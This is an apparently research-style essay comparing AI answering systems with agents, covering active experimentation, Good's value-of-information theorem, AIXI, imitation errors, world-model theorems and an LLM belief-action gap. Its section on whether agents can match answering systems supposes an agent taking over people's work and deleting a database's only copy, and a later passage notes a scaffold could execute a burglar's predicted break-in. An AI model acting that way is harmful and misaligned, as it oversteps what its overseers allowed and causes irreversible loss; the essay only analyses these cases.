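An experimenter can also choose where to look, which helps even when nothing hidden distorts the data. Suppose a threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and testing a point shows whether it is above or below the threshold. Someone given the results for ten random points knows only that the threshold lies between the highest point below it and the lowest point above it. That gap averages about 2/11, or 0.18, unless the threshold is close to 0 or 1. An experimenter who chooses the points can test the midpoint, then the midpoint of the half that still contains the threshold, and so on. After ten tests the gap is 1/1024. Getting the same precision from random points would take about 2,000 of them.

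Most of this gain comes from seeing each result before choosing the next point. If she had to choose all ten in advance, her best option would be to space them evenly, which leaves a gap of 1/11. Gwern cites a 2010 survey by Burr Settles for the general result that, on a simple problem, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

The gain is smaller for some problems. If the test comes out positive only inside a band 0.01 wide, halving is useless until a test lands in the band, which can take about 100 tests. Errors in the results also reduce the gain, because one early error sends the search into the wrong half.

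A system with no effector can still choose its questions, as long as it waits for a person to run the tests and type in the results.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) examined how choosing their own tests affects what people learn. Its 306 participants tried to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. In the harder version, the machine came on only when all the active objects were on it together. A third of the participants chose their own tests. Another third each watched one of these experimenters' tests and results. The rest proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's. In the harder version, 69% of the experimenters picked exactly the right objects, against 45% of the watchers and 12% of the proposers.

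The watchers had the same evidence as the experimenters, so an ideal reasoner in their position would have learned just as much. People seem to make better use of a result when it answers a question they already have in mind. The proposers did little better than random guessing among the 16 possible sets, which would be right 6% of the time. Some of them may have been confused, since they saw the result of one test just after thinking of another. Either way, planning good experiments did not help them without the results of those experiments.

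Samiei and colleagues also let six language models run tests on the machine. In the harder version, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, compared with 34 of 51 people, while the weakest model succeeded once. No model took the watcher's role, so the experiment can't show whether choosing their own tests helps models as it helps people.

### What is an answer worth?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a used car costs £3,500 and is worth £5,000 if the gearbox is sound and £1,000 if it isn't. The buyer thinks there is a 70% chance it is. If she buys, she gains £300 on average (0.7 × £1,500 − 0.3 × £2,500), so without further information she should buy.

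Now a mechanic offers to check the gearbox for free. She will buy the car only if the gearbox is sound, so her average gain is £1,050 (0.7 × £1,500) and the check is worth £750 to her. If he misses one bad gearbox in five, her average gain is £900 and the check is worth £600. If he looks only at the radio and nothing he finds could change her decision, his report is worth nothing. It can't be worth less than nothing, because she can always ignore it and buy the car anyway.

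In symbols, where a is an action, u(a) its utility and e the result of the inquiry:

E[ maxₐ E(u(a) | e) ] ≥ maxₐ E(u(a))

On the left, she chooses the best action after each possible result, while on the right she chooses one action for all of them. For any given result, the best action does at least as well as one fixed in advance, so choosing after the result also does at least as well on average.

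The proof assumes that getting the information takes no money, time or other resources, and that the buyer will revise her probabilities by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. It also assumes that asking has no other effects. If the seller takes offence and sells the car to someone else, the buyer may be worse off for having asked. Finally, the possible results must be mutually exclusive and cover every case. *Interventions in inquiry* (Carr, 2025) notes Salow and Ahmed's argument that the theorem fails without this condition.

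The theorem also applies to an answering system if we treat its answer as the action and accuracy as the utility. A common penalty for inaccuracy is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 or 0. A forecast of 70% for the gearbox has an expected penalty of 0.21, and a perfect check would reduce this to zero. So both kinds of system benefit from free information. But an agent often has to get information by doing something with other effects, a case Good's assumptions exclude.

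### Moves that players take back

Acting can also help someone think, even when it reveals nothing new. In the video game Tetris, pieces fall and the player turns and shifts them to fit the gaps below. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, found that players made some turns and shifts that carried out no plan. They argue that players make these moves because turning a piece on the screen shows how it fits more quickly and reliably than turning it in one's head. They call this *epistemic action*, as opposed to *pragmatic action*, which brings the player closer to a goal. A conference version, *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action* (1992), used keystroke records from more than 30 players.

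Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, recorded people learning the game and found that the share of moves they later undid went up as they improved. If the extra moves were just mistakes that players then corrected, they should have become rarer with practice. Maglio, Wenger and Copeland, in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, also describe experts turning pieces more than they need to, and discuss the idea that seeing a piece in several positions primes their memory. However, Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, report the opposite trend. If they are right, these moves may mostly help people who haven't yet learned to recognise positions at a glance.

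The Tetris result differs from the drug trial because nothing in Tetris is hidden. A player with enough time could work out where the piece fits without touching a key, whereas the hospital could not have learned what its drug does by thinking alone. A program that can check every placement in a few milliseconds would gain nothing from the extra rotations.

### Can an agent always match an answering system?

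According to Gwern, an agent can always match an answering system, since it can answer the query and then decline to act. This is true of the best possible policies, because adding options to a set can't make its best member worse. But a real agent may not have the best policy. Gwern himself says the agent needs enough data and must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile.

Suppose an agent can either advise people on a task or take it over. Taking over is one unit a day better than advising in one workplace out of five and one unit a day worse in the other four, and the agent needs ten days to find out which kind of workplace it is in. If it always tries taking over first, its average advantage over a system that only gives advice is 0.2 × T − 0.8 × 10 units after T days, once the trial is over. It is 4 units behind after 20 days and breaks even after 40. An agent that knew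 these odds would try taking over only if it had more than 40 days, so on average it would never do worse than the system that only gives advice, but an agent that has to discover the odds has no such guarantee.

Some mistakes can't be undone. If an agent learns not to delete a database by deleting the only copy, it can no longer answer questions about what was in it. People may also restrict what an agent can see because it can act. A hospital might let a program read every patient's file because the program can't change prescriptions. If it could, the hospital might withhold the files, and the agent would then give worse answers than the question-answering system it was supposed to match, even if it never intended to change a prescription.

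Gwern concedes that training an agent can also take much more computing power, and that it may need either more or less data. He still expects agents to have the advantage in the long run. One of his examples is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in human games and reached professional level. It then played against itself, explored positions that the human games didn't contain, and became superhuman. This is good evidence that acting improves learning, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Losing a practice game wastes only computing time, and the rules in practice are exactly the rules of the real game, whereas a hospital can't try out treatments under such conditions.

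The example also shows that a system can learn by acting and then be used only to answer questions. After training, a Go program can simply recommend moves. Gwern's argument is therefore stronger as advice on how to train a system than as a prediction that people will have to let it act afterwards.

### Other people's experiments

An answering system doesn't need to run a trial that someone else has run and written up. If its training data include a trial report that 70% of patients recovered with a drug and 60% without it, the system has information from an intervention as well as from observation. Pearl has argued that machine learning systems that only fit observed data can't reason about actions or experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational".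 A scientific paper can give its readers experimental data even if they had no part in the experiment.

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system could even learn to experiment by studying others' experiments. They made random causal networks of five variables, A to E. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed what changed, and then used the results to make one particular variable as high as possible. The learner was trained only to imitate the expert's moves. In the networks it studied, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the test networks E depended mainly on D or on a path through D. The learner found the new link by experimenting and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than simpler rules did, such as following correlations.

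In a version with ten variables, a cue indicated which five mattered, and the learner came to test only those, even in combinations it had never met in training. The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a game where it had to find out whether colour, shape or texture mattered. After four worked examples, it could identify the right property even if that property had not been the answer in any of them, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

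In all these tests, the system could still intervene. The system had learned by imitation how to investigate a new network, but it then had to carry out the experiments, and a follow-up showed that observing the network wasn't enough. The networks were also small and had no feedback loops, and the expert's demonstrations were nearly perfect and practically unlimited. Lampinen and colleagues say they aren't suggesting that passive learning is as good as active learning.

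They also discuss work by Ortega and colleagues on how imitation goes wrong when the expert knows something that the imitator doesn't. In the hospital's records, for instance, a patient who gets the drug is probably severely ill, because the doctors could see how ill she was when they prescribed it. A model that can't see this information might learn to prescribe as the doctors do. If it then treats its own prescription as the same kind of evidence, it will conclude that the patient is severely ill, although it has learned nothing new about her.

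Later work combines reading with experimenting. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) starts from a pretrained language model, because its training text contains many causal claims, and trains it further on interventions in the particular system under study. At each step the model proposes four interventions, and the program estimates how much the learner would gain from each by trying out the resulting data on a copy of it. Pretraining helps the model choose which experiments to try, but the model still needs their results to learn how this system works.

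### Does someone who is given every answer inquire?

The philosopher Jane Friedman (2026) describes an extreme version of the passive case in *The Examined Life*, a draft paper. She imagines a man called Chip with an infallible brain implant that gives him the answer a moment after he becomes curious about something. Friedman compares his morning with one of her own at a conference, when she checked the time, looked up somewhere to have breakfast and searched her bag for a charger. Chip would know the time, where to eat and where the charger was while lying in bed. He knows a great deal, but in Friedman's view he never inquires, because his curiosity never leads him to do anything.

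Chip's friend Bud has to speak his questions aloud to a device, which tells him the answers. Friedman thinks that Bud does inquire, but barely. Bud questions only the device, whereas people normally put questions to one another, to themselves (when they reason or search their memories) and to the world (when they look or listen).

Chip has accurate beliefs without any skill at forming them, so in this report's terms the epistemic intelligence belongs to the implant. Today's answering systems are not much like him. A language model that works through a problem before it replies does something similar to asking itself questions, which neither Chip nor Bud ever does. But it can't test anything in the world without an effector or a helper. The example also leaves out how the implant gets its answers. If Chip wonders whether an untested new drug works, something would still have to find out whether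 it does.

Friedman herself concludes that inquiry is valuable in itself and that Chip's life is worse without it. She accepts that asking is often the best way to get an answer. If a game show offers a million dollars for the number of jellybeans in a vat, and the man who filled it is there and will tell the truth, a contestant should ask him rather than count. But she points out that people come across many of their questions by looking around. On her walk to the conference, she noticed odd recycling bins and unfamiliar birdsong. Chip has less reason to look at anything, so some of these questions may never occur to him, and his implant answers only the questions that do. Similarly, an agent looking for old log files may notice a failing disk that nobody had thought to ask about.

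Chai and Railton write that "inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry". Carr also doubts that acts of inquiry are a separate class, because everything we do gives us evidence. Eating tacos, for example, taught her that the salsa hadn't gone off. But she argues that inquiry doesn't simply aim at accurate beliefs. In her example, a biologist studies a small, isolated ecosystem that changes unpredictably. If he burned it down, he could predict its future almost perfectly, since it would stay ash, but nobody thinks good science requires this. He would have made his beliefs accurate by changing the world to fit them.

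Experiments are still possible, because an act can change the answer to one question without changing the answer to another. The coin tosses in the drug trial change who gets the drug, but not what the drug would do for a patient who took it.

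## Can a predictor become an agent, and must an agent be a predictor?

A doctor who has the results of the drug trial, 70% recovery with the drug and 60% without it, can decide what to prescribe as soon as she has an aim. Decision theorists write this kind of choice as a rule:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | h, do(a)) · U(o)

Here h is the history so far, a is an action the system can take, and o is a possible outcome with utility U(o). P(o | h, do(a)) is the probability of that outcome if the system takes that action. The sum is the action's expected utility, and argmax picks the action that maximizes it.

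Suppose a driver can reach the airport by motorway, which takes 25 minutes nine times in ten and 70 minutes when there is an accident, or by a back road that always takes 35 minutes. If he wants to spend as little time as possible in the car, he should take the motorway, which averages 29.5 minutes. If he has to arrive within 40 minutes to catch a flight, he should take the back road. If he wants to miss the flight, he should take the motorway, because it gives him a 10% chance of missing it. The forecasts are the same in all three cases, and only U differs.

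An answering system can supply P. To make an agent, someone has to add U, a step that compares the actions, and an effector that carries out the best one. The comparison is easy to program when there are few actions, and Karnofsky's tool already makes it for any user who states what she wants. But the predictions must be about the effects of interventions. If the doctor applied the same rule to the 54% and 76% in the hospital's records, she would withhold a drug that works.

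### Solomonoff's predictor and Hutter's agent

The rule assumes that someone knows P. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict a sequence without knowing in advance what produces it. His formula gives every sequence x a weight:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight, as in Legg and Hutter's later measure of intelligence. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is the weight of x followed by 1, divided by the total weight of x followed by either symbol. For example, suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one 10 bits long and the other 15, and they disagree about the next symbol. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so its prediction gets a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

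No computer can carry out the whole sum. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the scheme as a universal but incomputable solution to all passive prediction problems. "Passive" means the predictions don't affect the data.

Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined this predictor with decision theory in 2000. The resulting agent is known as AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, builds it in two steps. He first supposes that the agent knows the true probabilities of its environment, μ, in which case the best policy is simply the one with the highest expected total reward. Then he replaces the unknown μ with a version of Solomonoff's distribution, ξ, that takes the agent's actions as input. In cycle k, AIXI chooses

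aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ

ξ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q that, given the actions a₁…aₘ, output o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The letters in round brackets show what each maximum or sum ranges over. Each program q is a possible environment, which reads the agent's actions and returns observations (o) and rewards (r). The square brackets contain the total reward from now until m, the last cycle of the agent's life. The sums average over what the environment might do. Each maximum stands for a later choice, which the agent will make using what it has observed by then.

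AIXI explores when doing so raises its expected total reward, although its formula contains no separate instruction to explore. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5, AIXI has never pulled the other, and two programs fit its history. In the shorter program the untried lever always gives nothing, and in the other, which is two bits longer, it always gives 1. The longer program has a quarter of the shorter one's weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 20%. With one cycle left, the untried lever has an expected reward of 0.2, so AIXI pulls the familiar one. With ten cycles left, staying with the familiar lever yields 5. Trying the other yields 10 if it gives 1 each time, and 4.5 if it gives nothing and AIXI switches back, for an average of 5.6 (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5), so AIXI tries it.

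AIXI replaces P with ξ and U with the sum of rewards. Solomonoff's method predicts rewards as it would any other number, whereas AIXI picks the actions that make them large. Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent than AIXI. But AIXI is as incomputable as the predictor inside it. His computable variant considers programs up to l bits long and allows each a time t, which takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. For l = 100, that is about 10³⁰ times t. So AIXI can't serve as a blueprint, but it shows that an ideal predictor needs little added to become an agent.

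### Putting a predictor in a loop

In practice, a short scaffold like the one in the website example does the job:

1. Give the model the end E and the record so far, and ask which available action would best serve E.
2. Carry out that action.
3. Add the action and its result to the record.
4. Return to step 1, unless E has been achieved.

Every call to the model is an ordinary query, and the model needn't be any different from one that only answers.

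The scaffold can ask the language model which action someone would take, or it can ask what each possible action would lead to and compare the results itself. Text about people doing things gives the model practice at both kinds of prediction. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that both are ways of filling in one joint distribution over actions and observations. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), SimuRA takes roughly the second approach, using a language model to simulate candidate actions before it acts. This requires much more computation as plans get longer, because with ten possible actions at each step there are 100,000 five-step plans.

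A simple way to make a predictor act is to ask it what an expert would do next and then do that. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can play chess because it can predict a grandmaster's moves. But in most cases, according to the paper, a model that predicts a capable expert doesn't make an equally capable agent.

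### When the model's own actions count as evidence

The previous section mentioned the problem of an expert who knows something her imitator doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box she opened and what she found, but the records don't show how she knew. It correctly predicts that she will open each box half the time and always find the prize.

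Now the model has to choose for itself. It doesn't know which box holds the prize, so it picks one at random, say box 1. In every record where the expert opened box 1, she found the prize there, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, using P(prize | box 1) = 1. The correct probability is P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because it depended on where the prize was, but the model picked at random.

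When the choices repeat, the error can compound. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitating model starts with machine 3. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, the odds that machine 3 is the best rise sixfold, from 1:4 to 6:4. The machine then pays nothing, which cuts the odds by a factor of three, to 2:4. The model's estimate of the probability that machine 3 is the best has risen from 20% to 33%, although the only new evidence is a loss. A model that treated its choice as an intervention would update only on the loss, and its estimate would fall to 8%.

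Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Two of the three models that counted their own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine. In the last five rounds, the three that treated their choices as interventions played the best machine 14 times out of 15.

Something similar can happen in conversation, because a language model's earlier sentences are part of the text it continues. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper. People who name an author in writing usually know who it was, so a model that has learned this pattern may treat its guess as reliable and build on it in later sentences.

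AIXI avoids this problem because its actions are inputs to the programs it considers, so a program gains weight only by predicting what the environment returns, not by predicting what AIXI does. For ordinary models, Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model chooses an action, the expert then reveals what she would have done in that position, and the model is scored on how well it predicted her. The expert must be available during training. When they wrote, it was an open problem how to do this from recordings alone. The error doesn't arise if the model can see everything the expert's choice depended on, and it is small if the observations reveal nearly all of it.

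Douglas and colleagues describe another failure that can happen even when nothing is hidden. In a card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with hearts wins half the time, whatever she does afterwards, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns the game from players who choose at random. Those who start with diamonds win only a quarter of the time, because most of them play a heart later, so two thirds of the winners started with hearts. When asked to continue as a winner would, the model therefore starts with hearts two thirds of the time. But it would always win if it started with diamonds, because it would then play two more, the only way a winner could continue.

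More records of the same players wouldn't help, because the model already predicts them perfectly. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions and their results removes both kinds of error in the limit. In the card game, the odds that it starts with diamonds double each time, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues note that developers already do something like this when they turn a language model into an assistant by training it on human ratings of its replies. So a predictor can become an agent as soon as someone connects it to an end and an effector, but it may need practice at acting to become a good one.

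### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Does every competent agent contain a predictor? The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps looking and reacting doesn't need an internal one. Two decades earlier, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had published the *good regulator theorem*, which claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem proves much less. It shows that under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible will always respond to a given state in the same way, which is also true of an agent that does the same thing in every state.

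Their own theorem is about a *world model*, an internal representation from which one can predict the results of actions. Formally, it is an estimate P̂ of the true probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Finally, the agent must be competent, which means that for each of these goals its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who sees only the agent's choices can then work out every such probability with an error of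 at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 for goals with 51 subgoals and at most 0.01 for goals with 5,001. The same limits on the error apply to an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9), if it maintains that rate on goals about ten times as long.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice between two goals and finds the point where its choice switches. Suppose a robot throws balls at a basket and hits 75% of the time. It has only one way of throwing, so it can't miss on purpose. An observer who doesn't know the hit rate tells it either to press a green button and then hit at most r times in 20 throws, or to press a red button and then hit more than r times. When r is 14, red is the better choice, with a 62% chance of success. When r is 15, green is better,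 with 59%. A perfect robot therefore switches from red to green at 15, which gives the observer an estimate of 15 out of 20, or 75%. The observer can get a finer estimate by asking for more throws. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, so the error also depends on δ.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to these agents. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it shrank with longer goals at about the rate the theorem predicts.

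### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem doesn't apply to agents with short horizons. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only pursues goals decided by its next step, its choices put no useful limit on the probabilities of outcomes, even if those choices are perfect. To pick the better of two buttons, the agent only has to know which is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Similarly, a thermostat needs no world model because a fixed reaction serves its one goal well enough.

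An agent can also be ignorant of rare events. If an action causes an accident one time in a thousand, the error bound for a perfect agent with 101 subgoals is about 0.0045, which is larger than the accident's probability. The agent could behave as if the accident never happened and still be as competent as the theorem requires.

An agent can contain a model in this sense without consulting it. An enormous table that listed the right button for every goal would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could calculate the 75% hit rate from it, even though that number isn't in the table. Richens and colleagues say their result proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Brooks could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that his machines consult a model. But he couldn't build a generally competent machine that lacked the information, so training one can't avoid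 the difficulty of learning how the world works. Conversely, an agent that plans badly may have a better model than its choices reveal.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed two of the assumptions. It allows the agent to act at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chooses between green and red by tossing a coin always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, without knowing anything about the throws.

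Cifuentes also allows the agent to see only part of the state, or nothing useful at all. Even an agent for which every state looks the same must have a model of the states. It has unlimited time, so it can press a button and then wander at random until it has happened to make all the required attempts. Its only real decision is which button to press, and for this it needs the true probability. It can achieve its goal without noticing. The result depends on stating goals in terms of the true state of the world. If they were stated in terms of what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

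Cifuentes also needs only much simpler goals. The original proof lists every order of hits and misses as a separate alternative, and 15 hits in 20 tries can happen in 15,504 orders. His goals have only two alternatives, such as several hits in a row or a single miss. The robot will choose four hits in a row over one miss (32% against 25%), but one miss over five hits in a row (25% against 24%). Those two choices alone show that its hit rate is between about 72% and 75.5%.

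Another 2026 paper, *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, considers agents that can infer their situation only from their own history. It argues that whatever such an agent has learned about the world must be in its memory, and examines what that memory has to contain.

### When conditions change

An earlier theorem is about adapting to changed conditions instead of new goals. Suppose a park warden predicts fires from dry grass and storms from a falling barometer. If a gardener waters the grass, fires become less likely, but if someone resets the barometer, storms stay just as likely. To adjust both forecasts correctly, the warden has to know that dry grass helps cause fires and that barometers don't cause storms. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general version in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. For almost all tasks of the kind they study, a system whose decisions stay close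 to optimal under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. If the decisions are optimal, the model is exact. If they fall slightly short, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

Richens and Everitt call these systems agents, but their proof covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying images and forecasting storms. It doesn't cover the robot, whose throws move the ball. The theorem therefore applies to many answering systems. An answering system that has to stay accurate while other people change the world needs causal knowledge, even if it never changes anything itself.

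Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that coping with changed conditions requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. For example, a robot that can predict how two gauges will move together can use that prediction to plan, whether or not one gauge drives the other. It needs to know which drives which only when someone disconnects one.

### Why a world model doesn't supply an end

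Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two older procedures. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a world model and a policy. Their own method infers a world model from a policy and a goal. A world model alone does not determine a goal or a policy. For example, putting a minus sign in front of the rewards in Hutter's AIXI formula would leave its world model, ξ, unchanged, but the agent would seek the lowest rewards it could find.

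A language model is still neutral in this way even though it has learned from text by people who had ends of their own. If asked what a burglar would do next, it may describe a good way into the house, and a scaffold could carry that out. But the same model can also predict what the guard would do next. Its training makes both ends available, and which one it uses depends on the question. A developer can have an excellent predictor of burglars and guards without ever asking it that question. To build a robot that reliably achieves any long sequence of goals in a building, however, a developer must give it, in some form, the information needed to predict what happens there.

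## Why does knowing what to do not ensure doing it?

The theorem about world models does not hold in reverse, since a system can have a good world model and still achieve very little. The insurance assessor who knew where to drill left the safe shut because opening it wasn't her goal. A burglar who wants the safe open and knows where to drill may still fail because the drill slips.

### Knowing how and knowing that

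In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a 1945 lecture to the Aristotelian Society, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the classic distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. In one of his examples, a clever chess player tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, yet he may still play stupidly, because he also has to see which maxim matters in the position in front of him.

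Ryle argued against the idea that an action is intelligent only if the person first thinks of the right proposition and then applies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes his main objection, from *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Thinking about a proposition is itself something people can do well or badly. If doing anything well required thinking well beforehand, that thinking would require earlier thinking of its own, and nobody could ever start. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) gives the example of an instruction manual. To follow it, a reader has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If she needed instructions for that too, she would need more instructions to follow those, and so on without end. So people must be able to use some skills without instructions.

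Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. On views of this type, as Pavese describes them in *Skill in Epistemology II*, knowing how to do something is knowing a true answer to the question of how one could do it oneself. Stanley and Williamson avoid the regress by denying that people must think about a proposition before they can act on it. Someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door usually just turns it.

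Stanley and Williamson still have to explain why a reader who has memorised a correct account of cycling falls off. They say she doesn't think of the method in the right practical way, and that doing so involves being disposed to behave in certain ways. This brings back much of what Ryle meant by ability. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, argues that they give us no reason to take their proposal seriously, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes it as highly contested, with later alternatives on both sides.

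Stanley and Williamson also separate knowing how to do something from being able to do it, so a machine's performance doesn't depend on who is right. They say a pianist who has lost both arms still knows how to play but can't. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that many philosophers have confused knowing how with being able. So even if an answering system had all the know-how there is, it might still be unable to perform.

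### From one right answer to a hundred right steps

A correct answer to "what should I do next?" covers one step, and most tasks have many. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ.

| Steps in the task | 99% right at each step | 99.9% right at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
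| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

On an exam with 100 separate questions, the two agents would score almost the same, since the first would make about one mistake and the second usually none. But the second agent can handle tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose an agent misunderstands one job in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99. It still gets 99% of its steps right, yet it also completes 99% of its jobs.

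The formula also assumes that the agent never corrects its mistakes. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle describes a skilled person as ready to detect and correct lapses. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and never retries would complete 100 steps about once in 38,000 attempts. If it notices each failure and can try a step up to three times, its success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and it completes the whole task 90% of the time. If just one of the steps can't be repeated, such as deleting a file that has no backup, its overall chance falls to about 82%. Retrying also takes time, and a driver who is about to miss her motorway exit may not have time to correct a mistake.

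To notice a failure, an agent has to keep track of what has already happened. A cook with a correct recipe still doesn't know what to do next if she forgets whether she has salted the soup. An answering system gets a description of the situation with each query, but an agent on a long task has to keep that description up to date, and every action can make part of it false. In the website example, the scaffold helps by passing the earlier command and the error message back to the model.

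The mistakes so far have been slips and lapses of memory. The next experiments examine a stranger failure, in which a system works out the right step and then takes a different one.

### A model that ignores its own arithmetic

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested language models on a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines. The model chooses from a row of buttons. Each gives a random reward around an average that the model doesn't know, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. If it always presses the button that has given the best rewards so far, it may never find a better one.

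A standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB) handles this by giving a bonus to rarely pressed buttons. In Schmied and colleagues' version, a button's score is its average payment so far plus √(1/N), where N is the number of times the player has pressed it. In one of their worked examples, the red button has paid 1.13 on average over three presses, so its score is 1.13 + 0.58 = 1.71. The green button has averaged 0.54 over four presses and scores 1.04, so red is the better choice. The player must try every button once before using these scores. Earlier in the same example, green has paid 1.41 on its only press, but yellow and orange are still untried, so the right move is yellow.

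The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its reasoning identified the right button in 87% of cases. But when its reasoning was correct, it pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of those cases it made the greedy choice, pressing the best-scoring button it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy figure as 64%.) In the worked example, this would mean writing that yellow comes next and then pressing green.

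The same greedy behavior appeared when the models were free to choose their own method. With ten buttons, the 27-billion-parameter model tried an average of 6.5 of them in 50 presses, even when it reasoned before each press. With twenty buttons, it tried fewer than half. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tended to press whichever button appeared most often in the record, however low its rewards. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from training on text, in which a model learns to continue patterns. When the researchers had every button tried once at the start, the largest model did nearly as well as UCB, so its main weakness was exploration.

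They then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions by reinforcement learning, which strengthened the reasoning that had led the models to press buttons with higher rewards. Both models collected more reward after training. The smaller one tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons, and an extra reward for untried buttons raised the share it tried to about 70%. The same kind of training raised its average result at noughts and crosses against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

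Imitation worked even better on the buttons. After training on 32,000 games played by a UCB program, the small model did about as well as UCB. UCB uses only the record of presses and payments, which the model also sees, so the problem of imitating an expert who knows more than the imitator doesn't arise.

This is good evidence that training can improve how models act, but it doesn't directly show how far training closes the gap between Gemma's arithmetic and its choices. The paper's main results don't repeat the 87% test on the trained models, which were smaller than the model originally tested. All three versions date from 2024 and were small even then. In early 2025, Everitt and colleagues found that larger models also failed to use all their abilities towards a goal they had been given.

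### Walking into a wall that it knows is there

One possible explanation is that a model loses track of the facts when it chooses. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in a small text maze where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They recorded 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to estimate where it believed it was, and used its moves to estimate how much it valued each position.

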